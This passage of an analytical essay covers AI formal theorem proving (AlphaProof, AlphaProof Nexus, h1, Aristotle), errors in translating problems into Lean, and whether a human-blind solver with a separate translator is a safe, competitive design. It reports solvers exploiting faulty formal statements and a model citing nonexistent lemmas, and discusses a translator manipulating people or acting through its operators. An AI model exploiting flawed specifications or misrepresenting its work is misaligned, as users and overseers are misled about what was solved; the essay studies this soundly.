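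The difference makes sense because a mistranslation does little harm in training. AlphaProof takes a formal statement and tries to both prove and disprove it. When Lean accepts the result, the system adjusts its language model to make the successful steps more likely. If the translator omits the condition n > 2 from Goldbach's conjecture, AlphaProof can disprove the resulting statement with n = 2. The disproof is valid and reinforces the useful habit of checking the smallest cases, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

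Training therefore needs a wide variety of statements that Lean can read, at a suitable range of difficulty, while a user needs one particular statement. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a newsletter analysis, likewise says that the team only needed a large stock of problems in Lean, and that it didn't matter if some differed from their originals. It also says that the contest problems were translated by people because of the risk of error.

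Translation errors still hurt training. A translator that produces many trivial statements wastes computing time, and one that cannot translate a whole class of problems leaves the solver without practice on them. But 80 million training statements do not show that a user could have typed an olympiad problem in English and received an answer.

### Where the people and Gemini came in

Gemini also contributed at the contest, where some problems ask for a number and a prover needs a candidate answer before it can start. According to Lemmata, Gemini proposed on the order of a hundred candidates per problem, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each. This resembles the competition version of miniF2F, where translators did worse because the problem no longer included the answer. Gemini could guess poorly because AlphaProof can reject wrong candidates quickly, so a strong solver made up for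 a weakness in the translator.

Neither system solved Problem 5. A snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with hidden monsters on it, and the contestant has to find the smallest number of attempts that is sure to be enough. The problem can be stated in a few English sentences and understood with almost no mathematical background. In Lean, the translator has to define an attempt, what the snail knows after each attempt, a strategy as a function from that knowledge to the next attempt, and what it means for a strategy to succeed. Lemmata reports that formalizing the problem apparently took the DeepMind team more than a day. About a third of the contestants received full marks, but AlphaProof made no progress.

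AlphaProof did solve Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. The problem is about functions that satisfy one of two equations, and Lemmata describes AlphaProof's proof as a long grind through cases. Like Goldbach's conjecture, the problem is short to state in Lean but needs a deep search to prove, though AlphaProof's success shows that the search is far less deep than Goldbach's. The snail problem was hard both to translate into Lean and to solve there because Lean's library had no ready-made idea of a strategy for this setting. A hard ceiling would require this link between difficulty in translation and difficulty in solving, though two problems are little evidence for it.

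Search time also varied widely between systems. Google DeepMind says that AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, so nearly all of a user's wait would have come from the translation. AlphaProof took up to three days on the problems it solved, so a faster solver would have shortened the wait substantially.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

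A system that reasons in English needs no translator. Google DeepMind was already testing one, built on Gemini, on the 2024 problems and called the results promising.

In mid-2025, the newsletter Lemmata described the contest between general models and formal provers as open. Every general model its author had tried could solve at most the easiest of the 2024 problems. The author expected a specialized system to beat a general one on the same budget, partly because a specialized prover can consult Lean at every step. The newsletter suggested that a general model would use the checker much more loosely, by writing a proof, having it checked and rewriting it. The general model's advantage, according to the newsletter, was its knowledge of mathematics written in English, which a formal prover may lack.

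General models caught up at the 2025 IMO. *AlphaProof at the IMO*, a personal blog, records that Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, scored at gold-medal level and that an OpenAI system did about as well. Both wrote their solutions in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system, with a gold-medal performance at the same contest. But the paper also notes that Aristotle adds a pipeline for informal reasoning to its proof search, so its success did not come from formal methods alone.

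These medals show that by mid-2025 a separate formal solver was no longer necessary to reach the top level of a school competition. General models may still need formal checking, because expert graders can read six solutions but not thousands.

Some later work reversed the order of the restricted-core design by proving a result in English before translating the proof into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) deals with a question that Erdős and Graham posed in 1980 about when a certain infinite sum is irrational. Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case by itself, one of four Erdős problems that DeepMind reported solving this way in December 2025. LeanMarathon's agents then converted the resulting paper into 8,513 lines of Lean, leaving no gaps in the proof. *OpenProver* (2026) describes a system that works in the same order. According to the paper, producing the Lean version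 is often harder than producing the English proof.

### AlphaProof Nexus with and without AlphaProof

In May 2026 Google DeepMind applied AlphaProof to open problems as part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, edits a Lean file that contains the theorem and a blank for the proof, then revises it using Lean's error messages. In the full version, ten copies work on a problem at once and share their unfinished proofs, which a cheaper Gemini model ranks by how promising they look. Any copy can pass a gap in its proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.

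The team ran the full version on 353 of Erdős's open problems, all those with a statement in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research conjectures in Lean. The system solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars each. After every success, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement expressed the original conjecture.

They then ran simpler versions on the same nine problems to find out which parts mattered:

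| System | Solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Lean, AlphaProof and shared proofs | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean only | 9 of 9 |
| Smaller Gemini models and Lean only | 0 of 9 |
| AlphaProof alone | 0 of 9 |

A large general model with a proof checker was enough, but the specialized solver, AlphaProof, was not enough by itself. On the six problems that the team reports in detail, adding AlphaProof to Gemini made it more efficient on two and left performance about the same on four. The full system cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simple one on two of the hardest problems, and about twice as much on the rest.

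The comparison has weaknesses on both sides. The nine problems were the ones the full system had solved, so the comparison leaves out any that only the simple version could solve. The simple version had 100 attempts at each problem, while the full system had ten attempts with ten copies each. AlphaProof worked alone in its low-compute search mode, without the extra training on variants of a problem that had helped at the IMO, so its score of zero probably understates what it could do at full strength. These weaknesses would not explain how Gemini and Lean alone solved all nine.

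The improvement in simple loops surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues, who had built their elaborate system because such loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They credit the improvement to better general models and to Lean's error messages, which catch mistakes in the model's reasoning. They expect the full system's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink. Aarhus University, where one of the team works, describes the strongest current systems, both formal and informal, as typically built around frontier general models.

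This result matters more for the restricted-core design than the medals do. Nexus still writes its proofs in Lean and Lean still checks them, so it keeps the part of the design that makes a result trustworthy. It no longer needs a strong solver that knows only formal mathematics. However, the evidence is about specialized solvers, not human-blind ones. AlphaProof was developed from a pre-trained language model, and nobody has spent as much on a human-blind prover as companies spend on general models, so how well one could do remains untested.

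### Which part limited Nexus

Nexus also gives two measures of the balance between translator and solver, one with human statements and one with machine statements.

On the Erdős problems, the solver was the limit. It failed on 344 of 353 problems that already had a formal statement, so better translations of those problems would have added almost nothing. The failed attempts the team examined showed failures of proof search. Gemini often put the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when instructed not to. Elsewhere it relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that did not exist.

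But translating new problems can add more solutions than improving the solver, even when the solver fails 97% of the time. The online catalogue of Erdős problems has more than 1,200 entries, so about 850 had no Lean statement for Nexus to work on. If Nexus solved these at the same rate of 2.5%, translating all of them would bring about 20 more solutions, twice as many as doubling the success rate on the existing 353 would. The estimate is probably too high, since some entries may lack a statement because they are awkward to express in Lean.

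For the second measure, Gemini translated 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences and their known properties. To catch mistranslations, the team first had Nexus prove that each formal definition produced the first few listed terms of its sequence. A wrong definition will usually fail this test. The test does not check the conjecture about the sequence, so people reviewed the results afterwards. They found proofs that settled 44 correctly stated and previously unproved conjectures, or 9% of the original questions.

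This is the closest thing on record to a complete translator and solver working on open mathematics, and it did better than the Erdős run. The questions suit it because each sequence has a short definition and comes with its own test data. The count of 44 was taken after human review, so it doesn't show how often Gemini mistranslated a question. The translator and solver were both versions of Gemini, so the translator was not weaker than the solver.

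### A simple loop around a general model

Five months after Nexus, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a general model can go in Lean without a separate prover. The researchers worked at Meta but mostly used other companies' models. Their program, also called h1, gives a model a Lean file to edit, immediate error messages and tools to search Lean's library. When Lean rejects a finished attempt, a model summarizes what worked and what failed, and the process starts again. The program does not tell the model how to plan a proof or divide it into parts.

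Two sets of 100 theorems allow a comparison with specialized provers. One is FATE-X, which contains doctoral-level algebra problems on which every model scored 0% in Lean in mid-2025. The other contains research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled.

| Theorems proved out of 100 | Specialized prover | DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-X | 34 (Leanstral 1.5) | 43 | 90 |
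| Settled research conjectures | 50 (AlphaProof) | 64 | 78 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, matched AlphaProof's 50 conjectures at an estimated limit of 30 cents per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 produced Lean-accepted proofs of all six 2026 IMO problems for about $8 each. Two years earlier, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 had solved four of six, some after days of computing. Of 236 conjectures that Formal Conjectures lists as open, h1 settled eight (3%). It also exposed several Lean statements that did not express the intended conjecture.

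The comparison with Nexus is especially useful because both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five Erdős problems, a single long attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, against 76% at $317 for the full Nexus system. On a sixth, Problem 125, Nexus succeeded, but all sixteen of h1's attempts failed because Lean ran out of time. Adding AlphaProof to Gemini had made Nexus more efficient on this problem and only one other, so a specialized prover may still be useful for some proofs.

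Moalla and colleagues draw on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They mostly compare a simple loop with elaborate hand-designed procedures, many of which also used general models, so the comparison is only partly about separate solvers. They conclude that researchers should try a general model with good feedback from Lean before designing anything more complicated.

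Feedback from Lean mattered a great deal. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, proved 63 of the FATE-X theorems with the company's Opus 4.8 model. It proved 73 with h1's Lean tools in place of its usual ones, and h1 itself proved 83 with the same model. Gemini 3 Flash proved 69 of 100 university competition problems in h1, but only 18 in another simple loop that makes it rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors. Lemmata expected general models to be held back because they used the checker more loosely, but they used it much more tightly once someone built the right connection. So the component that general models still benefit from is a proof checker, which needs no intelligence to report precisely what went wrong.

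Models may have seen older competition problems or their solutions in training, and Moalla and colleagues cannot measure how much this helped. This is less of a concern for the 2026 IMO, which took place after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that solved it. The comparison with rival systems also calls for caution, because Moalla and colleagues wrote h1 and chose its settings but relied on published scores for many of the others.

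### Who wrote the statements

In nearly all of these results, the solver started from a formal statement it did not have to write. People translated the IMO problems for AlphaProof in 2024. The 2026 IMO statements that h1 used came from Axiom, a company with its own Lean prover, and h1's open problems came from Formal Conjectures. *OpenProver* needs the theorem in Lean before its Lean mode can start. *LeanMarathon* received its target theorems in a separate file, alongside the papers it was to formalize. According to its acknowledgements, *LEAP* (2026), another system for proving theorems with general models, also used Lean statements written by people, both for its olympiad test set and for the Erdős problems it tried.

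The headline scores are therefore values of s, the solver's success rate on well-formed problems. Effective accuracy is s multiplied by the translator's success rate, which few teams report for the same problems. Effective accuracy may be much lower than the headline score. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78 of the 100 settled conjectures in h1, while in the FormalTCS tests it wrote a correct Lean statement for only 10.5% of recent research theorems. Multiplying these figures would be misleading, because the theorems were different and the translation test was strict. But even if the true translation rate were several times higher, a fully automatic system would fail more often in translation than in proof.

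Math, Inc.'s agent Gauss turns mathematical papers into Lean. According to Scientific American, its developers gave it only Maryna Viazovska's paper on the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, and it produced around 120,000 lines of Lean, which have since passed verification. To do this, Gauss had to translate every definition in the paper as well as the main theorem. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on the project, told the magazine that Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, so this kind of formalization isn't possible there yet. The same lack of coverage held back the first AlphaGeometry, and neither a general agent nor a separate solver can overcome it without first writing the missing definitions.

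### What a company's own account leaves open

Most of the strongest results come from the companies that own the models. A published Lean proof requires little trust because anyone can run the checker on it, but an ordinary proof needs experts to check it. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, mentions a 2026 result from OpenAI that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called a milestone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes what appears to be the same proof. Outside mathematicians, including Gowers and Noga Alon, checked and simplified it, and Gowers judged it good enough for the strongest journals. Their review is strong evidence that the proof is right, but experts don't have time to check thousands of proofs this way.

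To learn whether a separate solver was necessary, researchers have to run the system without it, as Tsoukalas and colleagues did with Nexus. They also reported 344 unsolved problems alongside the nine solutions, so readers can better judge the chance of success on another problem. Their cost of a few hundred dollars per solution excludes what they spent on the unsolved problems, as they acknowledge.

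OpenAI's claimed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, offers neither comparison. In that work, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. Moalla and colleagues cite it as an example of a scale that h1, which works on one file, cannot reach. If the claim holds, a large group of cooperating agents can settle a major mathematical problem. However, we cannot tell from the number of agents how much the result depended on the model, its instructions or help from people, and outsiders cannot rerun the work with a restricted solver in place of the agents to see what it would have cost.

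## Cases in which the solver answered a mistranslated question

In nearly all the headline results above, people had written the formal statements. In *From 67% to 97%*, Igor Rivin (2026) had Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean system, write its own for 823 problems from *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, a classic collection by Pólya and Szegő. Lean accepted a complete proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the formal statements meant the same as the original problem.

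The 67% in Rivin's title is therefore the share of faithful statements. The 97% is the share of faithful statements that Rivin reports for his own pipeline (97.4%), though it is easy to confuse with Aristotle's proof rate.

About 803 problems received a proof, but only about 554 had a faithful statement, so at least 249 of the proofs were of mistranslated statements. Effective accuracy was between 65% and 67%, depending on how many of the unproved problems had faithful statements. A perfect solver would raise the proof rate to 100%, but it could not raise effective accuracy above 67.3%.

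As the solver improves, the gap between its proof rate and its effective accuracy widens. Suppose a weaker prover had proved half of the faithful statements and half of the unfaithful ones. Its proof rate would be 50% and its effective accuracy about 34%, a difference of about 16 points. At Aristotle's proof rate, the difference is about twice as large. Moving from the weaker prover to Aristotle would raise the proof rate by 48 points but effective accuracy by only about 32, so the proof rate alone would overstate the improvement for users.

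Rivin gives three examples. One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way, if they can go on either pan of the scale. Aristotle proved that there is always a way, but not that there is only one. In the other two examples, it proved supporting lemmas but never stated the main theorem. Those two are incomplete proofs more than mistranslations, and a simple check for a final theorem might catch them.

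Rivin uses his write-up to advertise his formalization service, and he does not explain who judged the statements or how. The method of judging could matter a great deal, since the model that judged the miniF2F translations approved far more of them than the experts did. His ranking of other systems has the same weakness, but it suggests that a specialized prover need not be the best translator. In that ranking, the general model GPT-5.4 stated 85.2% of the problems faithfully.

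### Erdős Problem 728 and its missing upper limit

Cases from research problems are better documented. AlphaProof Nexus took its Erdős problems from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that now has 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. The collection's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), shows several faulty statements next to their corrections.

Problem 728 concerns factorials (n! = 1 × 2 × … × n). The question is whether a! × b! can divide n! × (a + b − n)! when a and b are each at least some small fixed fraction of n and a + b exceeds n by about C log n, for a chosen constant C. This excess is small compared with n when n is large. The first Lean version required a + b to be greater than n + C log n but set no upper limit.

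Without that limit the problem is trivial. If a equals n, then a + b − n equals b, so the two products are identical and one divides the other. Since b has no upper limit, n = a = 10 and b = 1,000 satisfies the conditions for moderate values of C. (The first version also allowed fractions of 1 or more, for which n = 1 and consecutive values of a and b work.) The corrected version adds that a + b must be less than n + C′ log n, for any C′ greater than C. Setting a equal to n then fails for small values of C′. Since b must be at least 1 and less than C′ log n, n must be large, and the required fraction of n is then far greater than C′ log n.

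The upper limit was also missing from the English text, so the translator had not misread anything. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, when the wording on the Erdős problems website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. GPT-5.2 Pro then gave a positive answer, and a new run of Aristotle based on that answer produced a formal proof on 6 January. The problem now counts as solved by AI, but only because people had settled which version of it was meant.

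### Solving an easier version

In late 2025 Aristotle proved a Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124, which had been open for about 30 years. In the online thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two obscure 1997 problem collections, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one in the original 1996 paper. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997.

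The formal statement also contained an unintended assumption. An extra assumption makes a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof did not use this one, so the result holds without it. The solver's strength made up for this error but could not correct the choice of version.

Buzzard also pointed out that the proof was very short, which he thought unlikely for most interesting problems. James Hanson objected that no theorem of logic prevents an interesting result from having a short proof that everyone has missed. Bloom thought the problem was about as hard as a competition question and that few people had tried it. A short proof is therefore a reason to check the Lean statement, but the statement may be correct and the proof may have been missed because few people looked for it.

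The mathematician John Baez mentions a plainer case, Erdős Problem 480, for which Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalization.

Solvers can also exploit a question that doesn't specify what type of number the answer should be. Suppose a Lean file asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 and leaves a blank for the answer. If the solver fills in the rational number 1, Lean uses ordinary division and accepts the answer. If it fills in the natural number 0, Lean uses whole-number division, which makes 1/2 equal 0, and accepts that too. *Formal Conjectures* describes this hazard and its remedy, which is to fix the type of number before the solver sees the question.

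Systems that work in ordinary language also misread questions. According to *From Solvers to Research*, Google DeepMind used such a system to screen 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. *LeanMarathon* reports that only 6.5% of 200 human-graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct", and it presents a complete Lean proof as the remedy. Lean would reject the faulty arguments among the rest, but it would accept a sound proof of a misread conjecture.

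### When an easy answer reveals the slip

In Erdős Problem 918, the solver helped the translator. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and its chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. Erdős and Hajnal asked whether some graph has ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂, although every part of it with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number *at most* ℵ₀. An early Lean draft of the question required *exactly* ℵ₀.

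No graph can meet the draft's conditions, whatever the answer to the real question. If a part with ℵ₁ points is coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must have ℵ₁ points, because ℵ₀ colours with at most ℵ₀ points each would cover only ℵ₀ points. No two points of that colour are joined, so they form a part that needs only one colour, not the ℵ₀ that the draft requires.

AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which prompted the maintainers to check the sources. Erdős and Hajnal had written "at most" in 1968, but Erdős's 1969 article left those words out, and the website used the 1969 wording. If AlphaProof had been too weak to find the trivial solution, the draft could have remained an open problem for much longer.

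A counterexample can show even more clearly what is wrong with a translation. Problem 58 in Ben Green's list of open problems involves two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of one set plus some member of the other must be composite (greater than 1 and not prime). The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N is 1, both sets contain only the number 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This counterexample shows the translator almost exactly what to fix, since Green meant the question for large N.

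A mistake in a definition can make many statements vacuously true. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials with only odd coefficients. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, with zeros above its highest power, and zero is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so a solver could immediately prove any claim about all such polynomials. The corrected definition checks coefficients only up to the highest power.

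To catch these errors, the maintainers ask contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition, and such tests and supporting statements make up 36% of the collection. They also regularly run AlphaProof and other provers across the collection and inspect any proof or disproof by hand. In their experience, these inspections mostly turn up faulty statements rather than solved problems. When nobody knows whether a conjecture is true, a person still has to decide whether a disproof settles it or results from a mistake in the formal statement.

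### What the stories leave out about frequency

Case reports cannot show how common mistranslation is. People publish the surprising failures, and provers expose only errors that make a statement unusually easy to settle, so a slightly wrong but very hard statement attracts no attention. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 faulty statements, equal to about 4% of the collection's present size, but this counts only the errors someone noticed. In 87% of the corrected statements, the translator had misrepresented a clear source or misunderstood Lean. In the rest, the source had omitted something or was itself wrong.

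A random sample is better evidence. The team drew 100 statements from the parts of the collection that are not open conjectures, and after publication it checked them all. At least 14 were unfaithful:

- seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals;
- four could not be proved as written;
- three were weaker than the originals, so that a proof could count as a success it had not earned.

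People with expertise in Lean had reviewed these statements. Raw machine translations do worse. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) cites a set of 200 machine-written statements. Lean could read all of them, but experts accepted only 35%.

Even a few weakened statements matter when the real problems are very hard. If 3% of open conjectures were weakened enough to be easily provable, a set of 353 would contain about 11 such statements, more than the nine that AlphaProof Nexus genuinely solved from a set of that size. Before inspection, more than half of the apparent solutions would then be false. The 3% comes from settled results and may be wrong for open ones. As solvers improve, the share of false successes on such problems should fall, because a modest solver already proves the easy statements and later gains come mainly from faithful ones. On textbook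 problems, the gap instead grows as solvers improve, because a strong solver proves nearly everything, faithful or not.

### How much the translator repairs after feedback

The usual repair loop passes Lean's error messages, such as a report of an unknown name, back to the translator until Lean accepts the statement or the attempts run out. The loop doesn't use Lean's ability to find proofs.

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* measured what the loop repairs. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a general model, translated 186 undergraduate textbook problems, first in one attempt and then with up to three revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each statement matched a reference version, ignoring errors of form in statements that Lean had rejected.

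| | One attempt | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by Lean and right in meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Right in meaning, but Lean rejects it | 61 | 41 |
| Readable by Lean, but wrong in meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong in both ways | 14 | 4 |

The loop raised the share of problems with faithful, readable statements from 51% to 70%, a net gain of 36 problems. It repaired 39 of the 91 original failures (43%) and spoiled three statements that had been correct. The paper attributes about two thirds of the net gain to repairs of form. Of the 61 statements that had been right in meaning but unreadable, the loop repaired 23 and left 38 unrepaired.

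Of the 16 original errors of meaning, 14 disappeared and two remained because of faulty reference versions, but eight new ones appeared elsewhere. The messages from Lean cannot explain the 14 repairs, because Lean sends no message about a statement it can read. The most likely explanation is that the model wrote a different first draft under the new procedure. Another method in the same experiment supports this. The model wrote four drafts without seeing any error messages, kept the first that Lean could read, and also ended with 131 successes, as many as it had with error messages.

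More rounds of revision would add little. In a variant of the method, the share of readable statements rose from 50.5% to 72.0% after one revision and only to 75.3% after three. Every method failed on sixteen problems, typically because the model had invented a plausible name for something in Lean's library. Lean can report that a name does not exist but doesn't supply the right one.

The measured improvement in meaning also depends on the judge. A program that compares the structure of two Lean statements found no improvement, with 44.1% before and after. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* argues, with examples, that the program penalizes harmless rewording that Lean's rules forced on the model. That is plausible, but human experts have not checked the verdicts.

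A solver can provide feedback on more than errors of form. In the DRAGO repair system, Vaccarino and colleagues use extra solver runs to locate errors in a runnable statement. If a set of scheduling constraints has no solution, for example, DRAGO removes groups of constraints in turn to find the ones that conflict, then reports the conflict to the translator. Across five benchmarks, accuracy was 12.9 points higher than with a single attempt. DRAGO can still miss a wrong constraint that is compatible with all the others.

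Comparing the statement with the request in ordinary language does not necessarily catch the remaining mistranslations. In *VeriTrans*, Liu and Srivastva (2026) had a model translate 2,100 English specifications into logic and back again, and kept only those whose wording was still similar enough to the original. This retained 68% of the specifications, but the solver's answers on them were no more accurate, at about 94% correct compared with 94.5% without the filter. A model that compared meanings instead of wording might do better, as LeanScorer did on mathematical statements.

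Almost all of the system's errors were on specifications whose conditions conflicted. It was right on 89.1% of these, compared with 99.8% of specifications whose conditions could all hold together. One would expect this gap if the translator sometimes loses a condition, because the conflict then vanishes and the solver correctly finds a solution to the smaller problem.

### Errors that a stronger solver can expose

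A solver's response to a translation error depends on how the error changes the statement. The table shows what a perfect solver would return in five cases. In one, from Naskręcki's lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026), a theorem meant to cover every prime above 2 applies only to a prime equal to 4.

| Slip | Example | What a perfect solver returns |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Green's question asked for N = 1 | A counterexample |
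| The assumptions contradict each other | A prime equal to 4 | A proof of the contradiction |
| The statement has a trivial answer | "Exactly" in Problem 918 | A very short proof or disproof |
| Part of the claim is missing | Weights without "exactly one way" | An ordinary proof |
| The question is different but sensible | The easier version of Problem 124 | An ordinary proof |

A stronger solver helps when a translation error makes a statement false, contradictory or trivial, as long as someone examines the result. It does not help with the weights or Problem 124, where it only produces the misleading proof more often.

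Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the audited sample, a strong enough solver might expose the four that cannot be proved, and perhaps two weakened ones that may have trivial shortcuts. The other eight would probably look normal. But AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in ten runs at each of two compute levels, so it did not expose even the four unprovable ones.

A second, independent translation could reveal some of the remaining errors. If one translator omits "exactly one way" and another includes it, a strong solver can show that the second statement implies the first but may fail to prove the reverse. That is a reason to ask the user which one they meant. The comparison fails when both translators make the same omission or when the source is ambiguous, as with Problem 728, and someone must then decide what the question is.

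Experienced users of these systems often write the formal statement themselves. FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reproduces an account of how Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize a proof for Erdős Problem 367 but wrote the final Lean statement by hand to guard against AI exploits. The whole formalization took two to three hours.

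## Whether such systems can compete with general agents

Alexeev's handwritten Lean statement shows one drawback of using a formal solver. An expert has to spend time formalizing the question before the solver can start, whereas a general agent accepts the question as the user puts it. If customers prefer that convenience, a restricted-core design could go unused and so protect nobody, even if it is safer.

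Hubinger assesses the competitiveness of every safety proposal he reviews, since a proposal to do nothing would also be safe. He splits competitiveness into two parts. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build its AI in the proposed way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

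### STEM AI's few uses and large prizes

In 2020, Hubinger expected the training cost of STEM AI to depend on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, a question he left open. Results since then are mixed. AlphaGeometry showed that a nearly human-blind solver is feasible in one narrow field, but in broader mathematics, general models with a proof checker had overtaken specialized provers by 2026.

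He thinks that confining an AI to science and engineering could drastically limit its uses, but that a purely technical success, in protein folding or nanotechnology for example, could easily be worth more than anything other forms of advanced AI would bring. Such a success might even give its developer enough of an advantage to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

Both can be true if most of the value lies in a few problems. Suppose a general agent can do a thousand kinds of work worth 1 unit each. A technical solver can do only ten of them, but can also make one discovery worth 2,000 units that the agent cannot. The solver is then worth 2,010 units and the agent 1,000. If a later agent can make the same discovery, it is worth 3,000, and the solver no longer offers anything the agent lacks. Hubinger's optimistic case therefore depends on there being valuable problems that people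 can state formally and that general agents cannot solve.

He also describes a drawback that would remain even if the technology worked. STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want, because its safety comes from not reasoning about people. It could make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. A translator would change this only slightly. It could pass the solver some formal pieces of safety work, such as proving that a program has no exploitable bugs, but there is no ready way to state formally whether an AI's aims suit its users.

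### The strong-translator dilemma

Different authors have made parts of the argument against the two-part design. Put together, it has four steps:

1. A weak translator misstates or rejects many requests, so users lose much of what the solver could do for them.
2. A strong translator has to work out what users mean, so strengthening it produces a capable general model of people.
3. A capable model of people could manipulate them, which is the danger that human-blindness was supposed to remove, so the split gains less safety.
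4. Such a translator can also do much of the work itself, and customers may buy it without the solver.

Some requests are as easy to translate as Goldbach's conjecture and others need no translation, so the dilemma applies in full only to work that is both hard to state formally and worth a deep search.

One reply to the second step is that a translator can be good at stating problems without being good at solving them or at acting in the world. When an experiment hid names and times from the translator, the models solved far less and were no less accurate, which supports this reply. Evidence from research mathematics is less encouraging, because the models that translated best were also among the best at proving.

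Stating a problem well can also take knowledge of how solvers work. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) compares optimization models written by language models with models written by experts. An optimization model is a formal list of choices, limits and a quantity to minimize or maximize, such as cost. In one example, the language model's version was correct but took Gurobi, a commercial solver, about 236 times as long as the expert's version. The expert had restated the problem in terms of prices for the shared resources, which gave the solver far fewer variables. In another example, the language model's version took 178 times as long. For every language model in the comparison, most of the correct versions ran slower than the expert's.

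The translator does not need to have this kind of skill. Turning a correct formal model into a faster equivalent takes no knowledge of people, so a solver without that knowledge could learn to do it. The translator would only have to get the first version right. That still requires it to understand the user, so the reply does not answer that part of the second step.

Designers can also limit what the translator can do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, identify three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). They claim that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. A translator with no tools, no memory between requests and no output except a formal statement would have few affordances, however well it understood people.

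But the translator in a restricted-core design also reports the answer to the user, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even an AI confined to a computer can act through the people who operate it. Ordinary software could write the report instead, which would work for a staff roster because it is just a table. It would work less well for a theorem, since many users need a plain-language account of what the solver proved.

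A strong translator also adds little new danger if companies already sell general models of the same strength. Separating the translator from the solver would still allow a solver far more capable than any system that models people, as long as the translator can remain much weaker than the solver. The translator could not then supervise the solver, because Bengio and colleagues require a system that guards an AI to be at least as capable as that AI. A proof checker would check only the proofs.

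The risk that customers buy only the translator grows as models improve. In an earlier example, a model answered 1% of hard requests alone and 18% with a solver that succeeded on 90% of faithful statements. Suppose the next model answers 50% alone and translates 60% faithfully. With the same solver, it answers 54%, so the advantage of adding the solver shrinks from 17 points to 4. The solver has to keep moving on to problems that general models still cannot solve and that somebody wants solved.

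An easier way to sell the solver is also available: letting general agents call it as a tool. Customers would get the agent's understanding and the solver's strength in one product. For safety this is the worst arrangement, because it would give a superhuman solver to an agent that models people.

### Requests that are formal when they arrive

Some requests need no translator because their inputs are already formal. The input to a protein-structure program is a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the protein. A chip-layout program starts from a machine-readable list of components and connections, and a computer can measure the length of the wiring in the result. Computer code is also formal, and tests define part of what it should do.

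AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best example of a human-blind tool that customers want. It takes no requests in ordinary language, yet Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, says it has revolutionized biology. She also says that tools like this leave science fragmented because each works in a single field, and she proposes a general model trained on scientific data from many fields. In early tests on fluid dynamics, models first trained on biological fluids or ocean simulations did better at aerodynamics and astrophysics.

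If that pattern holds, a broad scientific model could beat narrow tools without knowing anything about people, which would strengthen the case for STEM AI. The difficulty is preparing the data. Ho says scientific data usually need deep expertise to clean and interpret, so experts do much of the translation before training instead of before each request.

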